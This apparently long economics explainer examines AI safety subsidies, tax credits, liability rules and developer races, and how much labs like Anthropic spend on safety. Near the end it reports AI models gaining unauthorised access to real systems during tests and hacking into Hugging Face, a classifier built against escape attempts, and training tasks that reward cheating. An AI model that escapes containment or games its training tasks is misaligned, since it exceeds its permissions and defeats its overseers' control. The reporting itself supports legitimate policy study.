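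With an even split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 raises safety as long as both firms stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for every split that gives both firms a share, some weak standard reduces safety. If the firms can renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the standard of 0.49, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the work, but safety still falls to 0.49.

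Setting standards for both firms avoids the problem. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the deployer must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 18.75 to 25 cents. Each firm would like the other to do more but can't rely on a promise, so both gain from a legal requirement that they could not have secured by contract.

Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply how a subsidy would affect safety, although their paper does not study subsidies. Without a standard, a 36% refund to either the developer or the deployer would raise safety from 0.50 to 0.64. The other firm would not cut back, so with an even split it does not matter which firm the payer reimburses.

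With the standard of 0.49 in place, it matters who is reimbursed. A 36% refund to the developer has no effect, because the developer still earns more by doing no safety work and so has no costs to claim. The same refund to the deployer makes it willing to add 0.39 by itself. If the developer also adds its usual 0.25, the product reaches 0.64 and the developer earns 25.8 cents, more than the 24.5 cents it gets for doing nothing. The developer therefore resumes its safety work. If a government regulates deployers but subsidises only developers, the subsidy could have no effect.

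### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers total safety, whichever firm it applies to. Two differences between the models explain this.

The models differ first in how the deployer responds when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, the deployer makes up the whole difference to reach its target, so a standard below that target changes nothing. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, each further unit of safety work costs the deployer more than the last but brings in the same revenue. The deployer therefore adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, unless a standard forces it to add more. Such a standard lets the developer shift some of its work to the deployer.

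The other difference is when the firms agree on a price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they set the revenue split before either does any safety work, so the developer keeps its share even if it leaves the deployer with high costs. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after the developer has finished its work. A developer that has done less safety work must accept a lower fee, because the deployer will pay less if it faces extra costs.

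Changing either assumption would remove the backfire from the example with the standard of 0.49. Tsoy also mentions that Laufer and colleagues do not model competition between deployers, but the result can be explained without that difference.

Both kinds of contract seem plausible for AI. A hospital that compares finished models before buying one is closer to Tsoy's deployer. A hospital with a long contract may receive updated models at a price it agreed to before the developer tested them, which is closer to the other theoretical model. For long contracts, a payer or regulator has more reason to set requirements for both the developer and the deployer.

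### When the deployer cannot see how safe the model is

Tsoy assumes that deployers know how much safety work the developer has done, and that the contract can also fix how much the deployer does. Under these assumptions, if the law moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) instead assumes that only the developer knows how much it has invested in accuracy. Under this assumption, it matters a great deal who is liable. The paper studies a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, who decides whether to follow an AI's advice and whether to pay for a check first.

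Suppose an engineer earns $20,000 for a design, half of all designs are unsafe, and an unsafe one does $100,000 of harm to other people. The AI has sound information 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. A design it approves still has a 10% chance of being unsafe. For $2,000, the engineer can run a check that detects 90% of the cases where the AI guessed, and will abandon any design that fails it.

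| Who is liable for the harm | Engineer's expected profit without a check | Engineer's expected profit with a check |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | $10,000 | $13,400 |
| The developer | $20,000 | $14,400 |

An engineer who is liable for harm will pay $2,000 for a check that cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 1%. If the developer is liable instead, the engineer skips the check. Refunding the full $2,000 would not change this, because the check's main cost to the engineer is the lost income from abandoned designs. Even with the refund, the engineer would expect to make $16,400 with the check, which is less than without it. A payer that wants deployers to check AI outputs may therefore have to leave them with some of the liability as well as pay for the checks.

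Concern for reputation can partly replace liability as a reason to check the AI's advice. In the example, the engineer would run the check even without liability if an unsafe design also cost them more than about $62,000 in lost reputation. But De Chiara and colleagues show that a professional with a reputation to protect may also become too cautious when the developer is liable. They may refuse to use the AI at all because they know they would not bother to check its advice.

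If the professional is liable, the developer invests nothing in accuracy beyond what freely available technology provides, because buyers cannot see the improvement and will not pay more for it. A partial refund does not solve this. Even if a government paid 90% of the cost, the developer would bear the other 10% and get nothing in return. The government could instead pay for independent accuracy tests and publish the results, so that a more accurate model could earn a higher fee. The developer would then be in a position closer to the one in Tsoy's model.

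The other solution is to make the developer liable, which gives it a direct reason to improve accuracy but weakens the professional's reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only if that leads to worthwhile checks. In the example, a check is no longer worth $2,000 once the AI has sound information more than about 93% of the time. Above that level, making the engineer liable produces no checks and still gives the developer no reason to improve. The better rule may therefore change as AI becomes more reliable.

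They also consider a compromise in which the developer is liable only if the professional has checked the AI's output. This gives both the developer and the professional a reason to take care, and leaves few cases in which the professional alone should be liable. But a court must be able to tell whether the professional checked the output, which raises the problem of verifiable controls again. A developer's promise to cover its customers' losses would also shift liability towards the developer, with similar effects on checking.

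### Agents that use someone else's platform

AI agents add a third party. A person may ask an agent to log into their account on a shopping site and buy something. If the agent makes a mistake or leaks data, it may harm the site and its other users as well as that person.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user, an agent's developer and the platform that hosts the account. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the developer receives only part of the benefit when it makes its agent safer, so it spends too little on safety. If the platform can block any agent, it can protect itself, but it can also wait until the developer has adapted its agent to the site and then demand a large share of the profits. A developer that expects this will invest less from the start.

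A refund could correct the first problem. Suppose a control costs the agent's developer $2 million and prevents $3 million of harm, of which the developer would have borne $1.2 million. The developer would buy the control only if at least 40% of its cost were refunded. But even a full refund would not stop the platform from blocking the agent later.

Zhang and Xu propose certification instead. An agent that meets set requirements, such as keeping auditable records and collecting only the data it needs, would have a protected right to use the account. The platform could still block any agent that failed to meet them. In the example, the developer would pay for the control if certification required it and access to the platform would add at least $800,000 in profit. The public would pay nothing towards the control, though users might pay more for the agent.

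Certification works best for agents that need access badly. It gives a developer no reason to exceed the standard and, like a refund, rewards only verifiable controls. Certification does better than either extreme in Zhang and Xu's simulations, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from real platforms. They also expect the best arrangement to vary. For example, the case for letting the platform decide is stronger when an agent could expose many other people's private messages.

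## Do safety subsidies still work when developers are racing?

Tsoy's model leaves out races between developers. In a race to release first, a subsidy can make AI less safe, because developers can spend the money on speed. In the models below, a refund limited to safety work does better than a general subsidy, and a payment that depends on reaching a set level of safety does best. These results are theoretical, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

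### How a refund can pay for speed

The refund rule s = 1 − φ comes from a model in which a firm decides only how much to spend on controls. A racing developer also decides how much to spend on speed. Suppose it spends $40 million a year on safety and $60 million on speed. A 50% refund on safety returns $20 million. If the developer leaves its safety work unchanged and puts the refund into speed, that spending rises by a third, to $80 million. Its system may then be harder to make safe, and its rivals may cut their own safety work to keep up.

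The refund rule also corrects only part of the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the risk each firm imposes on others, and the contest itself. A refund of 1 − φ offsets the risk to others, but a developer would still gain by taking the prize from a rival.

### When cheaper computing power lowers safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers that buy computing power (*compute*) and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a further loss.

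A developer that puts X_p of compute into performance and X_s into safety achieves

P = B·X_p^β and S = A·X_s^α / P^θ,

where P is performance and S is the odds of avoiding a disaster. Odds of 19 to 1, for example, mean that the developer is 95% safe. A and B describe how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β describe how quickly the results grow with more compute. The exponent θ describes how steeply the cost of safety rises with performance. If θ is 2, doubling performance cuts the odds to a quarter unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

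When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose the price of compute halves and each developer keeps spending the same amounts. Each developer then has twice as much compute for both purposes, which multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half, the odds fall by 29% when θ is 2 but rise by 19% when θ is one half. Developers will also adjust how much they spend, but this does not reverse the effect.

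A general subsidy, such as free cloud computing or a research grant that a developer can spend as it likes, works like a price cut. Whether it helps therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured for severe accidents. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, but they also mention reasons for hope. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe, and in one study language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That study tested everyday behaviour, so it is weak evidence about disasters.

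### Which developer should get the money?

A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the payer wants, because the developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to worry about rivals and can use its cheap compute for safety. But unless θ is low, a smaller subsidy to one developer makes disaster more likely than no subsidy would, so the payer would in effect have to buy one company a monopoly to reduce the risk.

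If the payer can afford only a modest subsidy, the best recipient depends on how the rivals differ. Suppose one developer gets more performance from the same compute. When θ is high, both developers are tempted to cut corners, and helping the weaker one narrows the gap and makes the race fiercer. Subsidizing the stronger developer is less harmful because it relieves some of the pressure on that developer. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and the greater danger is that the weaker one falls behind and starts cutting corners, so it may be better to subsidize the weaker one.

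Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy that halves the price of compute. Subsidising only the more productive developer is safest when θ is moderately high, but subsidising neither is safest when θ is very high.

Developers may also disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Subsidising the more cautious one reliably improves safety only if its rival is far too optimistic and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the rival is just slightly too optimistic, subsidising the rival can be safer, because the cautious developer will not cut safety much to keep up, whereas an optimistic one that falls behind might. For the same reason, when developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one.

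These claims are less certain than proven results. Jensen and colleagues could not prove them in general, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and checked that each claim held. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, concludes that changing the price of compute for some or all developers is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

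### Paying for safety, or only for enough of it

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarizes later work by the same three researchers, compares subsidies that developers can use only for safety, subsidies for developers with a certified level of safety, and penalties for developers that miss that level. It finds that all three improve safety more than a general compute subsidy does. The certification-based subsidies and the penalties can be much more effective than safety-only subsidies, both in the safety they achieve and in what they cost.

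The formulas from the 2023 paper show how this can happen. Suppose two identical developers compete for a prize worth $10 billion, and a disaster, which either could cause, would cost each of them $5 billion. Both α and β are one half, θ is 2, and without intervention each developer is 95% safe. These numbers are invented. In the table, all compute is valued at its full price.

| Scheme | Performance compute per developer ($ million) | Safety compute per developer ($ million) | Subsidy per developer ($ million) | Chance of disaster |
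|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 677 | 226 | 0 | 9.8% |
| 50% off all compute | 1,192 | 514 | 853 | 11.2% |
| 50% off safety compute only | 755 | 391 | 196 | 8.4% |
| 15% off all compute for a developer that is at least 97% safe | 543 | 420 | 144 | 5.9% |
| $120 million penalty for a developer that is less than 97% safe | 490 | 343 | 0 | 5.9% |

With half-price compute, each developer more than doubles its safety compute, but a disaster still becomes more likely because each also buys 76% more performance compute. To offset that increase, developers would need to more than triple their safety compute.

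The safety-only subsidy reduces the chance of disaster, but developers offset part of the reduction by competing harder on performance. Because they are safer, a further gain in performance adds less to their risk, so they buy 11% more performance compute. If they had kept performance unchanged, the chance of disaster would have fallen to 7.5%.

The certified subsidy costs less and achieves more because a developer that wants to stay at 97% must buy more safety compute each time it improves performance. That added expense leads it to improve performance less. The penalty works the same way, and in this example any penalty above about $111 million is enough. If θ were zero, a safety requirement could still raise safety but would not slow the race.

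Setting the requirement too high can be expensive. To get both developers to 98%, the payer would have to discount all their compute by about 36%, at a cost of about $420 million each. With a smaller discount, the developers would rather give up the subsidy and race.

Developers might welcome the penalty. In the example, it raises each developer's expected profit from $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion, because both spend less on racing each other and the prize is more likely to survive. Neither would slow down alone, because the other would then be more likely to win. When there is no race, as in Tsoy's model, fines lower profits.

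### What would a certificate have to measure?

A certificate for this purpose must show how safe a developer will be after it receives the subsidy. A good safety record is not enough, because a developer that was careful before may use the money to race. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* describes a scheme in which an auditor reviews a developer's spending plans and certifies the developer only if those plans would achieve the required level of safety.

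The auditor therefore needs to know how well safety spending works and how capable the new system will be, because the same safety work protects less when performance is higher. The auditor also has to check that the developer follows the plan. In the example, it must distinguish a developer with a 5% chance of causing a disaster from one with a 3% chance, and it can't do this from accident records if the disaster has never happened.

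A real certificate would probably cover only verifiable controls, and developers could neglect the rest. In practice, certified subsidies and penalties could therefore have at most the advantage they have in the model. An auditor's mistake could also lead to a penalty for a developer that was safe enough.

### When safety costs time, not money

A developer that takes precautions may lose more by falling behind than the precautions cost. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing over many rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster. They share a small benefit each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster may wipe out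 everything it has earned.

In the paper's main example, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed, and precautions cost 1 per round. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of disaster, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 61.0 | 30.8 |

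Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But both earn more when both are safe (51 each) than when both are unsafe (30.8 each).

Refunding the full cost of precautions would barely matter, because it would add only 1 to each of the safe developer's payoffs. A subsidy would have to add about 30 per round, thirty times the cost of the precautions, to make safety the better choice against any rival. Tax credits for safety spending are therefore poorly suited to a race that the slower developer always loses.

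Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more. If unsafe developers are v times as fast and the prize is large, private and shared interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between

1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v).

For v = 1.5, this range runs from 33% to 78%. Above 78%, developers come to choose safety without any intervention. Below 33%, they are better off on average if everyone takes the risk. But this calculation includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so if a disaster also hurt the public, society might want precautions at a much lower risk than 33%.

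Han and colleagues then add developers that reward or sanction each other. A reward is help from another safe developer, perhaps shared staff or knowledge, rather than a refund from a regulator. It speeds up the recipient and slows the giver. If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, developers that give rewards can displace unsafe ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 44%, compared with 78% for safe developers that help nobody. But developers that give rewards remain rare, because a safe developer does even better by accepting help and giving none.

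A developer can sanction an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct, which slows both of them. In the conflict range, sanctions usually reduce unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards do, and they can work even if they slow both developers equally. But when the risk is low, strong sanctions can stop developers from taking risks that would benefit them as a group. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and see a stronger case for sanctions when the danger is clearly high.

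A government could imitate these rewards by giving safe developers something that saves them time, such as priority in an approval process. Doing so would not slow the government down, so the model's shortage of reward givers would not apply.

### How many developers are in the race?

The number of developers can also determine whether extra money helps. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of finishing first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

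If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote more of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. As Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

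Below that number of firms, giving each one more resources can also make AGI safer when it arrives, but above it, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. In both cases AGI arrives sooner, which leaves less time for other preparations. A general subsidy might therefore help an industry of two or three leading developers and harm a more crowded one. Jensen and colleagues also find mixed effects, but theirs depend on how steeply safety costs rise with performance. A government would probably need to know both the number of competing firms and how steeply those costs rise before it offered cheap compute.

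Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several other policies can improve matters in some circumstances:

- Mergers or limits on entry can reduce the number of racers. Dziuda suggests combining such limits with support for the firms that remain.
- Limits on compute and other resources can help in a crowded race, but with few firms they may take away resources that would have gone to safety.
- A firm that can bind itself to a slower and safer approach can lead its rivals to slow down too.
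- A cautious public AGI project can offer a safer route and make private firms less hasty.

Having fewer firms could also raise prices and give the remaining firms more political power. A payer would have to weigh these drawbacks against the gain in safety.

### Which results depend on the form of the contest?

Small refunds change behaviour in Jensen and colleagues' model because a developer that slows down a little loses only a little of its chance to win. In Han and colleagues' model, a safe developer always loses to an unsafe one, so a refund has to be enormous to change behaviour. The real AI race may be closer to Jensen's model if customers buy from several developers, and closer to Han's if one breakthrough would let its owner dominate the market.

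The advice to help a cautious developer whose rival is very optimistic would no longer hold if a developer could also cause a disaster during testing, before anyone had won. The result that a huge subsidy to one developer removes almost all risk depends on the prize being a fixed size. If better performance is valuable in itself, the subsidised developer still has a reason to hurry after its rivals have given up.

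Developers may also be able to watch each other and change speed, which the models above largely leave out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate they don't control. Getting ahead of that knowledge exposes both firms to disaster. They race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up, without any subsidy. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

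Faster progress in safety knowledge makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. Paying for safety research that every developer can use might therefore slow the race, even if a refund for each firm's own controls would not. But funding alone cannot guarantee a slower race, because both firms may still race even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as they can develop AI. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

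*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If firms are very slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Paying for ways to verify that a rival has stopped could then do more good than paying for controls, although faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

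*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may hold back instead of racing, so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. In that case, a subsidy that speeds up deployment could correct the delay.

The nearest thing to evidence is an experiment with a game much like Han and colleagues'. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between a safe move, which cost 1 and advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which was free and advanced them 1.5 steps. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the prize was 100. Players who fell behind became more likely to choose the unsafe move. This supports the worry that a modest subsidy to one developer could make its rivals more reckless, but players in a short game have far less to lose than an AI company.

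## Have tax credits and grants changed what AI firms spend on safety?

Nobody appears to have measured whether tax credits or grants change what AI firms spend on safety. The main US proposals for an AI safety credit have not become law, so researchers have no scheme to study. Even if Congress passed one, its effect would be hard to detect, because no large developer appears to publish its yearly safety spending in dollars using a consistent definition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put more staff and time into safety in 2026 without any refund, and researchers might have attributed that increase to a credit if one had been in force.

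### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides the closest thing to a public figure on safety spending. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety work, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI agents carried out. Safety work here includes alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

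These shares are hard to convert into dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but that includes the cost of serving customers. Safety compute would have cost about $160 million over the six months if research took 30% of the total, and about $375 million if it took 70%. Neither estimate includes salaries, which may make up a larger share of spending on safety than on other research, because safety research often needs less compute than training a large model.

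A draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gave no figure for spending on safety research and described the returns on safety investment as unclear, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express.

The 6% figure also depends on how Anthropic sorts its work. When compute served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the figure is conservative. If such work took another 10% of research compute, counting half of it as safety would raise the share to 11%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16%.

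The share could also rise without anyone deciding to do more for safety. If agents drive a quarter of research compute and devote 12% of it to safety, while 4% of the rest goes to safety, the overall share is 6%. If agents drove half of the compute and both rates stayed the same, the overall share would be 8%.

A 25% refund would probably have a smaller effect than either of these. In the worked example, it raises the firm's spending on controls by 26%. The same increase would lift Anthropic's share from 6% to about 7.5%, a change too small to detect by sampling one week a year.

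Better records could help. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every computing job, including how much chip time it used and whether it was capabilities work. They argue that basic logging would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think more thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, the possible error is at least as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

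Their system would also need a category for safety work before a tax authority could use it. In their illustration, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and devotes 51% to serving customers. Tracking these shares is useful for checking a slowdown, but a company could shift compute to its customers without doing any more safety work.

### Staff, publications and pledges

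Outsiders have tried to judge safety spending from staff numbers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Within weeks, Anthropic alone had moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, a large number relative to that estimate. Olson's estimate could still be right for specialist safety researchers, but anyone designing a tax credit would need to decide whether engineers who protect a model from theft also count.

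Publications are another substitute for spending data. The LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* sets out to sort everything on the research pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This method misses work that a company keeps secret for security reasons, and it counts a cheap paper as much as an expensive one.

Pledges are even weaker evidence. In 2023 OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, so even if the company had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, writes in AI Frontiers that the team received 1% to 2%. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).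 The institute gave Anthropic the top grade, a C+. These grades don't measure spending, because a company can weaken a pledge and still spend more on safety.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put AI labs' investment in capabilities at tens to hundreds of times their investment in safety. Anthropic's 6% safety share works out to a ratio of about 16 to 1 in research compute, near the bottom of that range. But Anthropic presents itself as a safety-first company, so its ratio is weak evidence about other labs.

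### Safety work without a refund

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). The effort included 150 product engineers, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

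*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The engineers made up nearly 3% of that workforce, and probably a larger share in April.

Anthropic says it undertook the effort because its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because it was using so many autonomous agents that its old ways of monitoring them no longer worked. In the worked example, the firm stands to lose $300 million from an accident and spends $10.99 million on safety. If the potential loss rose to $400 million, it would spend $13.86 million, the same amount as with a 25% refund. Researchers who compared only spending before and after a new credit could not tell whether the credit or a larger potential loss had caused an increase.

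A credit might also have paid for work that Anthropic was going to do anyway. If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the effort, their time would have cost $18.75 million. A 25% credit on that amount would have returned about $4.7 million without adding any engineers.

The effort does not show that Anthropic would spend enough to protect outsiders, because a company has its own strong reasons to prevent theft of its model or its customers' data.

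More spending also left a serious gap. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside firm's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier work on containment and monitoring had not covered evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. A payer that looked only at the spring budget would have seen a large increase in safety work but not this gap.

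After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. OpenAI also paused some training after its models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept delays without a subsidy, at least after a public failure. They provide little evidence of how developers respond to the price of safety work, because that price had not changed. Much of what the developers gave up was probably time, which a credit for research spending would not refund.

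Some of Anthropic's other work would be hard to classify. In April it froze changes to its model training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. Anthropic has found that training on tasks that reward cheating can make a model behave dangerously. Fixing broken tasks probably also makes a model better at its job, so Anthropic could have had a commercial reason to do this work.

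### How ARI's credit would work

ARI began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include its 25% credit in that year's budget package, Axios reported. The credit covers research on topics including protection against attacks, data privacy, alignment, transparency, governance and fairness.

The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult technical agencies on definitions. ARI recommends that the credit expire after ten years, so that Congress has to review whether it works.

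The credit's three conditions were higher spending than the year before, published findings and a public policy on managing risk. The last would have required little change from the leading developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such a policy (Haykel, *AI Security Tax Incentives*), but it might have pushed others to write one.

Haykel gives the example of a fictional developer, Matrix, that has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He applies the 25% rate to the whole $40 million, which gives a credit of $10 million. So the credit applies to all qualifying spending, and the previous year's spending only determines whether the developer can claim it.

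Haykel then describes the $10 million as income that Matrix does not have to pay tax on, which would make the incentive much weaker. A $10 million credit cuts a company's tax bill by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income cuts it by only $2.1 million at the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, or about 5% of Matrix's research spending instead of 25%. In the worked example, a refund of this size would raise spending on controls by about $0.5 million instead of $2.9 million.

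Either version would be worth nothing to a developer that owed no tax that year, unless it could save the benefit for later. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive the credit in cash or sell it to another company. They would then get the money sooner, which matters most to a small developer that cannot easily borrow.

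The US already has a general research credit, which ARI's credit would complement. A general credit can make safety research cheaper, but it also subsidises capabilities research. ARI's credit would make safety research cheaper relative to other research, as long as the tax service could tell safety research from other research.

### Why the baseline matters

A *baseline* is the level of spending a firm must exceed to receive a credit. Haykel says ARI's baseline ensures that the credit rewards new research instead of subsidising existing work, but his own example does not support this, because Matrix gets a credit worth 25% of all its research spending once it spends one dollar more than last year.

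The table applies a 25% credit to the firm in the worked example, which would spend $10.99 million on controls without it. It assumes the firm owes enough tax to use the credit.

| What the credit pays for | Firm's spending ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Credit paid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no credit) | 10.99 | 3.3% | 0 |
| All spending | 13.86 | 2.5% | 3.47 a year |
| Spending above a fixed baseline of $10.99 million | 13.86 | 2.5% | 0.72 a year |
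| Any increase over last year, for a firm that keeps its spending steady afterwards | 11.22 | 3.3% | 0.06 in the first year, then 0 |

A credit only for spending above a fixed baseline keeps the full incentive at a lower cost, like the fixed floor discussed earlier. With either credit, the extra $2.9 million of controls prevents $8.3 million of expected harm, but the credit on all spending costs the government nearly five times as much.

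ARI's rule works much like a credit on all spending. The firm can raise its spending to $13.86 million in the first year, add one dollar each year after that, and still collect about $3.47 million a year. Unless the rule adjusts for inflation, the firm could do slightly less safety work each year and still qualify.

The rule works badly for a firm that needs a temporary increase in spending, as Anthropic did in April. Suppose an emergency leads the firm in the example to spend $20 million in one year. It would then have to spend more than $20 million the next year to claim the credit. Its cheapest option is to give up the credit for a year, cut its spending to $10.99 million and start again from the lower baseline. The chance of an accident in that year would be 3.3%, compared with 2.5% if it could return to $13.86 million and keep the credit.

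Paying only for increases over last year's spending would stop the government from funding old work, but it would also remove most of the incentive. Under a 25% credit, a firm that spends another dollar on controls now receives 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At 10% interest, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the firm gains only 2.3 cents, an effective credit of about 2.3%.

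If the credit pays for increases in spending but charges nothing for decreases, the firm could do better by alternating between about $13.9 million one year and $8.9 million the next. It would collect $1.2 million every second year, and its average chance of an accident would be about 3.3%, almost the same as without the credit.

A fixed baseline avoids these problems, but it soon goes out of date for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Suppose a developer spends $11 million on safety one year and, because it has grown, would spend $44 million the next year without any subsidy. With a fixed baseline of $11 million, it would collect 25% of the other $33 million, or $8.25 million, for safety work it would have done anyway.

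The government could raise the credit's baseline in proportion to a developer's total research spending, so that the developer would earn the credit only if safety took up a larger share of that spending. This would require a reliable way to measure the share, and it would give developers another reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work.

### Rewarding buyers and charging unsafe developers

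Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a research credit, tax benefits for buyers, and recapture of money from unsafe developers, which would pay for public safety work. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of their article, describes a version that also included extra taxes on developers that deploy systems with preventable risks.

Requiring a developer to repay past credits after an accident would give it slightly more to lose. Suppose the firm in the worked example receives the credit on all spending for five years, a total of about $17 million, and must repay it if an accident happens. An accident would then cost the firm $317 million instead of $300 million, so it would spend $14.4 million on controls instead of $13.9 million.

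An additional tax on unsafe developers could do much more. Combined with a 25% credit, a $450 million tax after an accident would put $750 million at stake for the firm and bring its safety spending to the efficient $23 million. But a firm with only $300 million of assets could not pay the tax, and might not be able to repay the credits it had already received.

Such penalties could also discourage developers from reporting incidents. Anthropic disclosed its July incidents itself. If disclosure had cost it several years of tax credits, it would have had a reason to interpret a "significant" failure as narrowly as possible. Smaller penalties for promptly reported incidents would reduce this problem.

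For the credit for buyers, Arbel gives the example of 10% of what a customer pays for a certified AI model. A developer that earned the certificate could win customers from rivals or raise its prices, so it would have a reason to meet the standard even if it could not claim a research credit. The incentive would also reach foreign developers that sell to American customers. Arbel compares this with US tax benefits for energy-efficient appliances, which he says led manufacturers in other countries to redesign their products.

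This part of the plan could cost far more than the research credit. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of it had qualified, a 10% credit for its customers would have cost $1.63 billion in six months, compared with the $10 million Matrix would receive in a year. A large reward makes the certificate more attractive but also gives developers more reason to lobby for an easy standard.

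Arbel accepts that nobody yet has a full set of criteria for a safe model. He would begin with basic requirements and update them once or twice a year. In the meantime, a certificate might reward general capability rather than safety, because more capable models also tend to score better on many safety tests.

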